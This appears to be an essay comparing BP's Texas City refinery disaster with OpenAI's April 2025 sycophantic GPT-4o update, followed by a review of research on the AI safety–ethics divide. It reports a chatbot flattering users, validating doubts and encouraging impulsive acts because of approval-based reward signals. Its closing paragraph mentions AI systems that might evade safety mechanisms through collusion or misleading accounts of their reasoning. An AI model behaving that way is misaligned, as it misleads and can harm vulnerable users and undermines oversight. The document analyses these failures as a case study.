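Other organisations relied on injury rates too, and Baker and colleagues doubted that BP was unusual in the industry. US law required companies to record injuries but generally not leaks or near misses. OSHA, the federal regulator of workplace safety, focused its planned inspections on sites with high injury rates. A refinery with a low injury rate could therefore escape the close inspection that might have revealed dangers the rate did not capture.

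### The numbers that nobody rewarded

BP did have more relevant measures. Texas City recorded 399 leaks and other losses of containment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. These figures alone do not prove that the plant was getting more dangerous. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, because staff also reported more near misses over the same period, up from 701 to 1,801. BP's count of overdue inspections, which was incomplete, fell slightly during those years.

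Other evidence pointed the same way, however. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and started a fire that caused $30 million of damage. In September, hot water and steam killed two workers who were opening a pipe. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety action items on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. Its process safety manager noted that the figure had dropped after BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. BP still collected the measure, but it seems to have lost much of its influence once it no longer affected pay.

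Reports to senior executives left out much of this. The refining division's risk report for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety to BP's chief executive and omitted the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. Each level of management combined the figures from several refineries, which made it harder to see that one was doing badly. Vaughan's structural secrecy describes this well but can't be the whole explanation, because senior executives had also visited the site and sat through presentations about the deaths.

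### What managers did with the warnings

In 2002 a new director responsible for the refinery found its equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study warned of a possible major accident but called the refinery's personal safety record excellent. In late 2004 the head of the refinery commissioned a survey of 1,080 employees. The consultants who ran it found that workers had an exceptional fear of catastrophe and thought managers were "too worried about seat belts".

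The warnings grew more specific in the weeks before the explosion. On 20 February 2005 the safety manager wrote in an e-mail that the refinery was on the verge of "something bigger happening". The safety department's business plan of 15 March warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever", and said their efforts had persuaded a senior executive to raise everyone's bonus.

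The refinery's head had already accepted the survey's bleak findings, and managers took the warnings seriously, but they responded as if the warnings concerned personal safety. Two of the three major accidents in 2004 were failures of process safety, yet the refinery responded with a drive to make workers follow rules and to punish those who deliberately broke them. Staff also recorded 48,000 observations of how people behaved at work that year. Staff watching behaviour can notice a missing harness but are unlikely to find a corroded pipe.

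Staff had misclassified earlier warnings from the unit that caused the explosion. Its stack had released flammable material eight times before. Staff recorded five of these releases as environmental incidents and did not enter the other three in any database. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. The operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records that showed it.

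### Had BP simply refused to pay?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board puts much of the blame on cost-cutting. BP set a target of cutting the refinery's costs by 25% in 1999, and in late 2004 it demanded another 25% cut for 2005. The refinery's head argued that this second cut was too deep given the plant's condition, and BP reversed less than half of it. In 2002, engineers had proposed connecting the stack later involved in the fatal accident to a flare, but managers chose a cheaper option.

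Baker and colleagues were more cautious. They did not find enough information to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, although they thought it had not always provided enough. They had not set out to assign blame for the explosion, so their report does not clear BP.

BP's vice-president for refining health and safety said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved. The vice-president probably said this to investigators after the refinery explosion, in which case it was also a convenient explanation, since being misled by a number sounds better than saving money on repairs. But the explanation fits the praise that executives gave the refinery before the explosion. The equipment probably decayed because BP was saving money, and the improved injury rate helps to explain why people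 who had been told about the decay felt able to wait.

BP could also have known better, because after three serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, it told the British regulator that injury statistics could provide a "false sense of security". It sent the lessons to its other sites but kept injury rates at the centre of its reports and bonuses. BP kept using the measure because it was built into a routine, as blast ratings were in Eden's history of nuclear planning.

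### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a different kind of measurement problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement of 29 April, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It published a fuller account on 2 May.

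In that account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives this sequence:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began releasing the update.
- Friday 25 April: it completed the release.
- Sunday 27 April: staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage.
- Monday 28 April: they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

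OpenAI admits that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems or those who depended on it emotionally.

The company traces this to training. After a model has learned from example answers, OpenAI has it write responses and scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

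In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if approval makes up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68 if approval makes up 40%. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to approval would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would produce a model that flatters users.

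### What each check could detect

| Check | What it could detect | What OpenAI says it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ability in maths, coding and chat, plus personality and general usefulness; none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy | Results "generally looked good" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and poor answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
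| A/B tests | Whether a small group of users liked the version, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Anything that an experienced person noticed while talking to the model | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |

Offline evaluations test a model on a fixed set of tasks before release, and A/B tests compare users of a new version with everyone else. For the most advanced models and risky new products, OpenAI also tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, and has people try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI does not say whether it ran either kind of test for this update, but neither would have been aimed at flattery.

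In its safety evaluations, OpenAI mostly assumed that danger came from users who wanted to do harm. A model that reassures an ordinary user about a bad decision does not fit that assumption, because the user is not malicious and the model has not disobeyed anyone. The company also tested answers about suicide and health, but a model can answer those questions correctly and still encourage someone to quit a job in a rage. OpenAI tested for problems such as made-up facts and deception too, but mostly used the results to track progress rather than to block releases.

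OpenAI had known about sycophancy for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, had a section telling them to avoid it. But OpenAI had no test that could stop a model from launching because it was sycophantic, and its research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

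The only remaining check was the expert testers, whom OpenAI calls experienced model designers and whose sessions it informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Why the A/B test was less reassuring than it looked

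The update's training had rewarded the model for earning users' approval, and the A/B test then measured that approval, among other things. A model trained this way should get more thumbs-up clicks whether its answers have become more useful or merely more pleasing. The good result was therefore better evidence that the training had worked than that the new model was good for people.

Users are also poor judges of flattery aimed at them. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Unlike a stranger rating the same answer, someone who shows ChatGPT a business plan usually hopes that the plan is good.

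An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A hypothetical test with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people. Suppose a new version harms all seven and they all dislike it, while approval among everyone else rises from 70% to 72%. Overall approval would still be just under 72%. If the seven enjoy the harmful conversations, which is quite possible with flattery, overall approval would be slightly higher.

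### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the most detailed account from outside OpenAI's own publications. The two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

The update, which staff called HH, was one of many candidates. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account mentions "usage patterns" as something such tests measure but does not give the result for this version.

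A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. One member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. According to three employees, the team also created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the discussion came before the launch decision, as the reporters say, the people closest to the problem had already identified it as sycophancy, and the company's later summary made their warning sound vaguer than it was.

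Another sign had come in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a great many e-mails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the messages had made the company aware of this new behaviour.

OpenAI staff searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, material related to child exploitation. Like the safety evaluations, these searches were aimed mainly at people using ChatGPT to harm others, and they did not yet cover self-harm or psychological distress. The company made its estimate of 0.07% only after August 2025, when it analysed a sample of conversations for signs of distress. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people possibly in trouble whom the earlier searches were not designed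 to find. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure harm caused by the product.

### The warnings of 2020

Some OpenAI employees had worried about vulnerable users long before ChatGPT. In 2020 the company sold access to its language model to outside developers, including Replika, an app in which people create chatbot friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with these companions. Adler recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings.

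Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about companion apps in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues said that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

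That ban addressed only part of Krueger's concern. A person can become dependent on a chatbot without exchanging erotic messages, and a rule for outside developers does little about a chatbot that OpenAI runs itself. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger and Adler spoke under their own names, but both had left OpenAI's safety and policy work by the time of the reporting, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. But the record of Krueger's tests and the 2021 policy change suggest that at least this warning was real.

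In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. But it was a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a product was helping people.

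### Did the numbers persuade OpenAI, or did growth?

Lambert thinks OpenAI's staff launched the update because they regarded the testers' impressions as opinion rather than evidence, unlike the numbers. Researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and in this case hundreds of signals probably looked good while a few people felt uneasy. New models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, so it can feel risky to hold one back on a hunch. OpenAI's description of its own decision closely fits Lambert's explanation, though it doesn't establish whether AI researchers in general undervalue such impressions.

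The other reading is that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more, and HH looked likely to achieve that. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley's product team. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and said that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

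The memo shows that growth mattered to the company, but it was written six months after the update and can't show why anyone approved HH. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* states that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. The article summarises the New York Times investigation but is more definite about motive than the original, in which the reporters write that performance metrics won out over "vibes".

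Lambert rejects the idea that OpenAI was deliberately farming engagement, and says that the people who train models' behaviour at leading companies hardly think about user retention. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out that motive, because the people who train a model don't necessarily choose which version to release. Lambert was also writing in May 2025, before the employees' accounts appeared.

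The quick withdrawal is also consistent with both readings. OpenAI gave up a version that people in the test had returned to more often, which suggests that it did not put growth above everything else. But its most vocal users hated the update, and a company interested only in growth would also have withdrawn a product that was publicly embarrassing it. The March version that OpenAI restored had problems too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the reporters say that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding, which were also measured but were not measures of growth.

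Both explanations are probably partly right. The wish to grow influenced which numbers OpenAI collected, and at launch meetings those numbers looked like neutral evidence about quality, so nobody had to argue that growth mattered more than users' welfare. Records of other launches could help separate the two explanations. Trust in numbers would be the better explanation if OpenAI regularly overruled uneasy testers because of good coding scores, while the wish to grow would be the better one if it overruled them mainly when a version increased use.

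The decision to release the update was also partly defensible. OpenAI could reverse the update in about a day, and it has not published how often its testers' unease had proved justified. If they objected to most new versions, one more objection would have been weak evidence of a problem. Even so, the company could have released the update more gradually instead of reaching all users within two days.

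### How BP's mistake differed from OpenAI's

Fewer falls barely changed the chance of an explosion, so BP's good injury figures were uninformative about that danger. OpenAI's measures were more misleading, because flattery itself could win users' approval and bring them back. Up to a point, a more sycophantic model would have done better in the A/B test.

BP and OpenAI also differed in the contrary evidence they had. BP had figures for leaks and unfinished safety work, and a survey in which employees described their fear of a disaster. Another measure would not have helped BP much while the injury rate still determined bonuses and reassured executives. OpenAI had no figure for sycophancy when it made its decision, so a new test, like the one its competitor Anthropic had built in 2022, could have made a difference.

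OpenAI also learned of its mistake within days, because users posted ridiculous answers online. ChatGPT told one user, who had jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, that the idea had potential. Slower harms are harder to see. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases extended over months and several versions of the model, so nobody can attribute them to an update that lasted about four days.

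We know much more about BP's decisions than about OpenAI's. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews, and Baker's panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. OpenAI investigated itself, so outsiders rely mostly on its own account and the recollections of employees, many of them unnamed.

### What each company promised

When BP set up the Baker panel in 2005, it promised to act promptly on the panel's recommendations. The panel made ten recommendations. One was to track process safety through measures of both past failures and current precautions, such as whether inspections were up to date. Another was to have an independent monitor report to BP's board every year for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for a director with expertise in process safety and a better system for reporting incidents. By the time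 the panel reported in January 2007, BP had begun monitoring several process safety measures at its headquarters and had announced more money and staff for the refineries.

The Safety Board made recommendations to BP, regulators and industry bodies, and 25 of the 26 had been successfully closed by 2025, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). A closed recommendation is one that the recipient has acted on, which is easier to establish than whether the action prevented an accident.

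In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people test new versions before release. Three days later it added more specific commitments to make sycophancy tests part of the launch process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and ask some volunteers to try new versions early. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

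OpenAI's most important commitment was to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH. But OpenAI did not say how strong such a warning would have to be or who would make the final decision, and unlike Baker's panel, it proposed no outside monitor to check whether it kept its promise.

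## Do AI safety researchers discount evidence from other fields?

OpenAI's promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch will achieve little if the people at the launch meeting don't find such evidence credible. One company's decision is not evidence of whether AI researchers in general find it credible. The available evidence, from a survey, two analyses of published papers and a study of software developers, only partly supports the field's critics.

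### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who worry about harm from AI mostly belong to one of two fields. AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of technology, and its researchers study harms that existing systems cause, such as hiring software that disadvantages women. AI safety took much of its early agenda from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025) recount in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such fears into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating.

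Ethics researchers say that worrying about distant catastrophes draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Engineers say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. Both complaints are about what deserves effort rather than which findings to believe. Discounting is much harder to establish than a difference in priorities, because a safety researcher can accept every finding about biased hiring software and still work on something else.

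### Asking researchers about studies of people

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about their views on human research. This meant any study that collects data directly from people through interviews, experiments or observation. Thirty-two of the 93 did technical work such as training and testing models, and 26 did sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. Another 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on philosophy and ethical theory.

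Each respondent read about four dangers:

- programmers lose their skills because they rely on AI assistants
- languages die out because AI works best in English and other dominant languages
- biased AI tools influence courts, hospitals and employers
- an AI system with goals of its own causes human extinction

They then rated, on a five-point scale, how useful various methods would be for understanding and addressing each danger. Only some of the methods involved studying people. For extinction, the methods included interviewing teams whose powerful AI systems had behaved in worrying ways, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its decisions.

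Bo and colleagues calculated how much higher respondents rated the human methods than the others. They then used a statistical model to estimate how this preference varied with the respondent's field, the seriousness of the danger and whether it was already happening. Someone who likes human research will probably rate it highly for all four dangers, so the model gives each respondent a separate baseline. Without these baselines, four answers from one person would be counted as if they came from four people.

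The model estimates that a sociotechnical researcher thinking about a serious, present danger prefers human methods by 0.74 points. The estimate is 0.38 lower if the danger is less serious, 0.33 lower if it lies in the future and 0.32 lower if the researcher is technical. If technical and sociotechnical researchers had the same preferences, a difference of 0.32 or more in either direction would arise by chance about 1.7% of the time (p = .017). The estimate for governance researchers was 0.24 lower than for sociotechnical ones, but chance could more easily explain that difference (p = .084).

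Adding up these figures gives the expected preference for each danger:

| Danger | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (serious, present) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Lost programming skills (less serious, present) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Lost languages (less serious, future) | +0.03 | −0.29 |
| Average | +0.39 | +0.07 |

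Technical researchers therefore rated human methods about level with the alternatives, and slightly higher on average. Bo and colleagues say that they "undervalue" human methods relative to sociotechnical researchers, but nobody knows the correct rating, and the same numbers could result from sociotechnical researchers overvaluing the methods they were trained in. The model also assumes the same difference between the fields for every danger, so the table can't show whether technical researchers are especially doubtful about human evidence on extinction.

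### Doubt, unfamiliarity and expense

The survey by Bo and colleagues also asked what had kept people from doing human research, with answers on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average, 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Concern that human studies were not robust or useful averaged only 1.2, and technical and sociotechnical researchers both gave it 1.1. The two groups differed much more on uncertainty about how to do such studies, which averaged 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers, and on preferring to use existing data, which averaged 1.7 and 0.71 respectively.

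This looks more like unfamiliarity than disbelief. An engineer who has never run an interview study probably won't start one, whatever they think of the results. But unfamiliarity can lead to discounting, because someone who can't tell a careful interview study from a careless one may trust neither. One technical student told the interviewers that qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than quantitative evidence.

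Other reasons had little to do with the quality of the evidence. Some researchers disliked the messiness of human data. One woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she thought colleagues would say she was doing "woman" research. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, planned to "shoehorn" social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Researchers under these pressures may value the evidence highly but still not produce it.

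There are also good reasons to be wary of human studies. A policy manager at a non-profit organisation said that existing trials of how people interact with AI were badly designed and poorly controlled. A philosopher questioned how researchers measure "trust in AI". Companies update their models so often that researchers can't always test each version on people. Students and paid online volunteers are easy to recruit, but they may not resemble the people at risk. One researcher had to abandon a human study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

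Several of the sharpest criticisms came from researchers outside the technical group, and some of them wanted more and better human research. A technical researcher in industry complained that colleagues were obsessed with single scores on arbitrary scales. Criticism of a method therefore does not reliably indicate prejudice against it, and the harshest critics may be people who know the method well.

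Bo and colleagues give explainable AI as an example of the harm that neglecting evidence about human behaviour can do. Researchers built tools to explain a model's decisions, assuming that explanations would help people use the model well. Later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much and make worse decisions, which tests of the explanations alone would not have revealed.

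Technical researchers also reported collaborating less with other fields than sociotechnical and governance researchers did (p = .001 for each comparison). This is worrying because, as with hidden profiles, information that only some people hold may not reach the others who need it. However, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area of research, so by their own account few were narrow specialists.

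The sample limits how far these results apply. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together. Only seven respondents worked in industry, although companies decide which models to release. Bo and colleagues suspect that opponents of human research were less likely to take part, which would make the true difference between the fields larger than the survey found. That is plausible, but the true difference could be smaller if the survey also attracted unusually keen sociotechnical researchers. Bo and colleagues disclose that they all do human research themselves.

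More fundamentally, the survey covered methods in general and did not test whether technical researchers would dismiss a particular finding if they were shown it.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied who researchers write papers with, rather than what they say. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 102,000 at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection, and found that 83.1% of the links were between authors in the same field. The figure would be about half if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

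The division is real but probably less sharp than the 83.1% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of authors in the network had used keywords from both fields in their papers. Yet 83.1% exactly matches their separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) if every author belongs to one field or the other. The calculation therefore seems to have left out authors with keywords from both or assigned each to the closer field, so it doesn't show how many had worked on both subjects.

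Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields is fragile, because 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections. They give this figure for papers in their abstract, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So this concentration comes almost entirely from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people link everyone else, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

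Another of their tests gives better evidence of a division. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the ethics researchers were not especially close to one another either, since only 15% of pairs within ethics were connected that closely.

None of this shows that either field discounts the other's evidence. Scientists tend to write papers with people who share their laboratory, equipment and funding. A heart surgeon who never publishes with an epidemiologist may still read epidemiology and change how they treat patients because of it. It is also possible to write a paper with someone and ignore everything they say. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields.

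### What the papers say about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) come closer to the question in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by examining whether papers discuss the other field's ideas at all. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both, and the authors checked 272 of the ratings. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement".

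Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their ratings can't detect a refusal, because almost any paper that keeps to its own subject gets low scores. Someone writing about protecting image-recognition software from tampering has no particular reason to discuss discrimination in hiring, or vice versa.

Some 60% of the AI safety papers in the sample never mentioned AI ethics, and 75% of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety. Outright rejection of the other field's concerns was rare, but it was more common in ethics papers (26 papers, or 1.48%) than in safety papers (6 papers, or 0.34%). By this measure, AI safety researchers discount the other field no more than ethics researchers do. But people who think a field is worthless usually don't bother to say so in print, so counting explicit rejections will miss most discounting on either side.

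Few ethics or safety papers did more than mention the other field in passing. Among those that did, papers from both fields questioned what tests of AI can establish. An ethics paper pointed out that a benchmark can measure what a model does but not how it affects people. A safety paper found that tools meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains "not". Researchers in both fields could check their own methods against these doubts.

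Some separation between fields may be useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that two fields working independently can follow different lines of inquiry, and that forcing them together could dilute both. Two groups that start from different assumptions are also less likely to make the same mistake. But they lose the benefit of separation if neither reads the other's results.

### What software developers mean by "AI safety"

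Most developers who put AI into a product adapt an existing model, often from a platform such as Hugging Face, and build software around it. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 such developers and analysed 16 of the interviews. When they asked an open question about AI safety, the developers talked about local engineering failures, such as a model giving offensive or illegal answers, leaking private data, inventing facts or putting a serious bug into someone's code.

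Developers were responsible for preventing these failures, so their focus on them doesn't show that they have a narrow idea of safety. The researchers were also interested in direct technical harm, and the interviewers steered participants back to it when they brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence. Some developers evidently had wider concerns, but we can't tell from the published interviews how many.

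Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 practitioners and compared their answers with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Of eight concerns, respondents rated irresponsible use by customers, such as relying on a chatbot for medical advice it isn't certified to give, the least important, at 4.21 out of 5. Yet irresponsible use, including over-reliance on AI, featured in 30.9% of the incidents. Respondents were most concerned about problems in the data used to adapt a model, at 4.56, but these problems featured in 7.6% of the incidents.

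Part of this mismatch arises because the database relies on what outsiders can see. A journalist can report that a company's software dismissed employees without human oversight, but will rarely learn about a flaw in the data behind a model. Also, although only six of the 16 interviewees had raised irresponsible use, 81% of the survey respondents rated it as very or extremely important. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is rough, but the result resembles what Beyer and colleagues found when they encouraged managers to name more problems.

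### Is AI safety too narrowly technical?

Ahmed and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI safety community had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and did not engage with work outside its ideological and disciplinary boundaries. Kroll, Smart and colleagues quote this passage and agree with it in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). Other critics trace the problem to the field's ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats the risk of human extinction as a priority. They argue that these ties have produced a community of like-minded people who shut out other voices.

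*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that AI safety researchers have confused safety with reliability. A model is reliable if it consistently does what its makers intended, but whether it is safe depends on what people do with it. Dobbe draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in everything that affects how a technology behaves in use, including its operators and managers.

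Reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary for it. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still be dangerous if the people using it want to persecute a minority. Aircraft fly safely with weather forecasts that are often wrong, because forecasters update them with new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe points out that the international report defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and defines a system as models combined with components such as filters and user interfaces, which leaves out the users.

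Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Engineers normally work out what a system must never do in a particular setting and then derive requirements for each part. They can't do this for a model that people can use for anything, because it has no particular setting.

Among other replies, defenders of the technical approach can say that the international report Dobbe criticises is less narrow than his paper's title suggests. He concedes that the report calls for system safety methods, although its executive summary does not mention them. The report also discusses two non-technical problems, competition between companies and how little governments know about companies' models.

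Defenders can also point out that technical work is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, and critics of the technical approach accept this. Kroll and colleagues say that testing a model's robustness and alignment is necessary for responsible design. OpenAI's sycophantic update supports both sides, because the harm depended on who was talking to the model, but a test of the model alone could have caught the flattery.

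Another reply is that the same model may end up in thousands of products, and nobody can study every school and clinic that uses them. Making the model less likely to invent facts helps a little in all of these places, including those nobody has studied. Dobbe answers that people should often avoid general-purpose AI where lives are at stake and build simpler systems that engineers can analyse. That is good advice for an airline, but it is less helpful for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use for everything from homework to medical questions.

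The field has also begun to change. Bo and colleagues cite recent large experiments on flattering chatbots and on how people become emotionally dependent on AI. One of their interviewees, a sociotechnical researcher who reviews grant applications, had seen funders of AI safety and ethics start to include sociotechnical work. Funders had previously asked mainly for technical proposals. A researcher who did technical work to get that funding may have ended up with a narrow view of safety, or may have held a broader view and needed a salary.

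The critics are largely right about where the field has put its effort, but there is less evidence that its members refuse to engage with outside work. In the survey, technical researchers valued human studies about as much as other methods, and in the published papers, safety researchers mentioned ethics more often than ethics researchers mentioned safety.

### When the critics do the discounting

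Kroll and colleagues want AI companies to learn from disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found in a stress test that rising interest rates would endanger it. They responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Most of the paper argues, sensibly, that companies should examine their incentives and their treatment of bad news as carefully as their models.

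But early in the paper they write that "we reject questions of risk “from AI,” as a disaster in itself". They also reject questions about hypothetical future inventions, especially when these distract from how risks arise in real systems.

One of their reasons is that accidents come from combinations of people, organisations and machines. They cite software that American health services used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers measured how ill someone was by past spending. Because Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, the software underestimated their needs. Examining the software for faults would not have revealed the problem, because it did what its developers had built it to do. On this view, asking about the risk "from AI" directs attention to the software instead of the combination that causes the harm.

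They also think that calling AI unprecedented gives people an excuse to ignore decades of safety engineering. And they object to the influence of those who warn about extinction. They argue that if society treats AI as a technical danger, it will turn to technical experts for answers to questions about power and justice, on which those experts have no special authority.

These are good arguments for studying organisations as well as models, but they don't show that a catastrophe is unlikely. A disaster caused by an AI system would also involve the company that built it and the managers who released it, and researchers could study all three together. The objection to the influence of the people issuing the warnings is weaker still, because a community can be narrow, well funded and right. Some of the Alberta engineers likewise set aside climate warnings because they distrusted the people who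 gave them, though Kroll and colleagues have much better arguments than those engineers did.

Researchers who study catastrophic risk can answer with Bostrom's argument that if nobody could recover from an accident, people have to study it before it happens, even though the evidence will be indirect. Safety engineers have learned mostly from past accidents, and Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood". But learning this way requires survivors who can hold an inquiry. A technical student whom Bo and colleagues interviewed described the aim as trying to "front-run" harms that have not yet happened.

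System safety is well suited to preventing losses that have not yet occurred. Its practitioners list the losses they want to prevent, then work backwards to the conditions that could lead to them. The list could include "people lose control of an AI system". Kroll and colleagues name limited imagination about what could go wrong as a cause of disasters. They also recommend the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and then tries to explain why.

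AI safety researchers also study whether AI systems, unlike valves, might look for ways round the safety mechanisms that control them, for example by colluding with one another or by giving a misleading account of their own reasoning. If a part of a system can respond to the precautions around it, engineers need to know a good deal about that part. The organisation is still just as important, because the company decides whether to install it.

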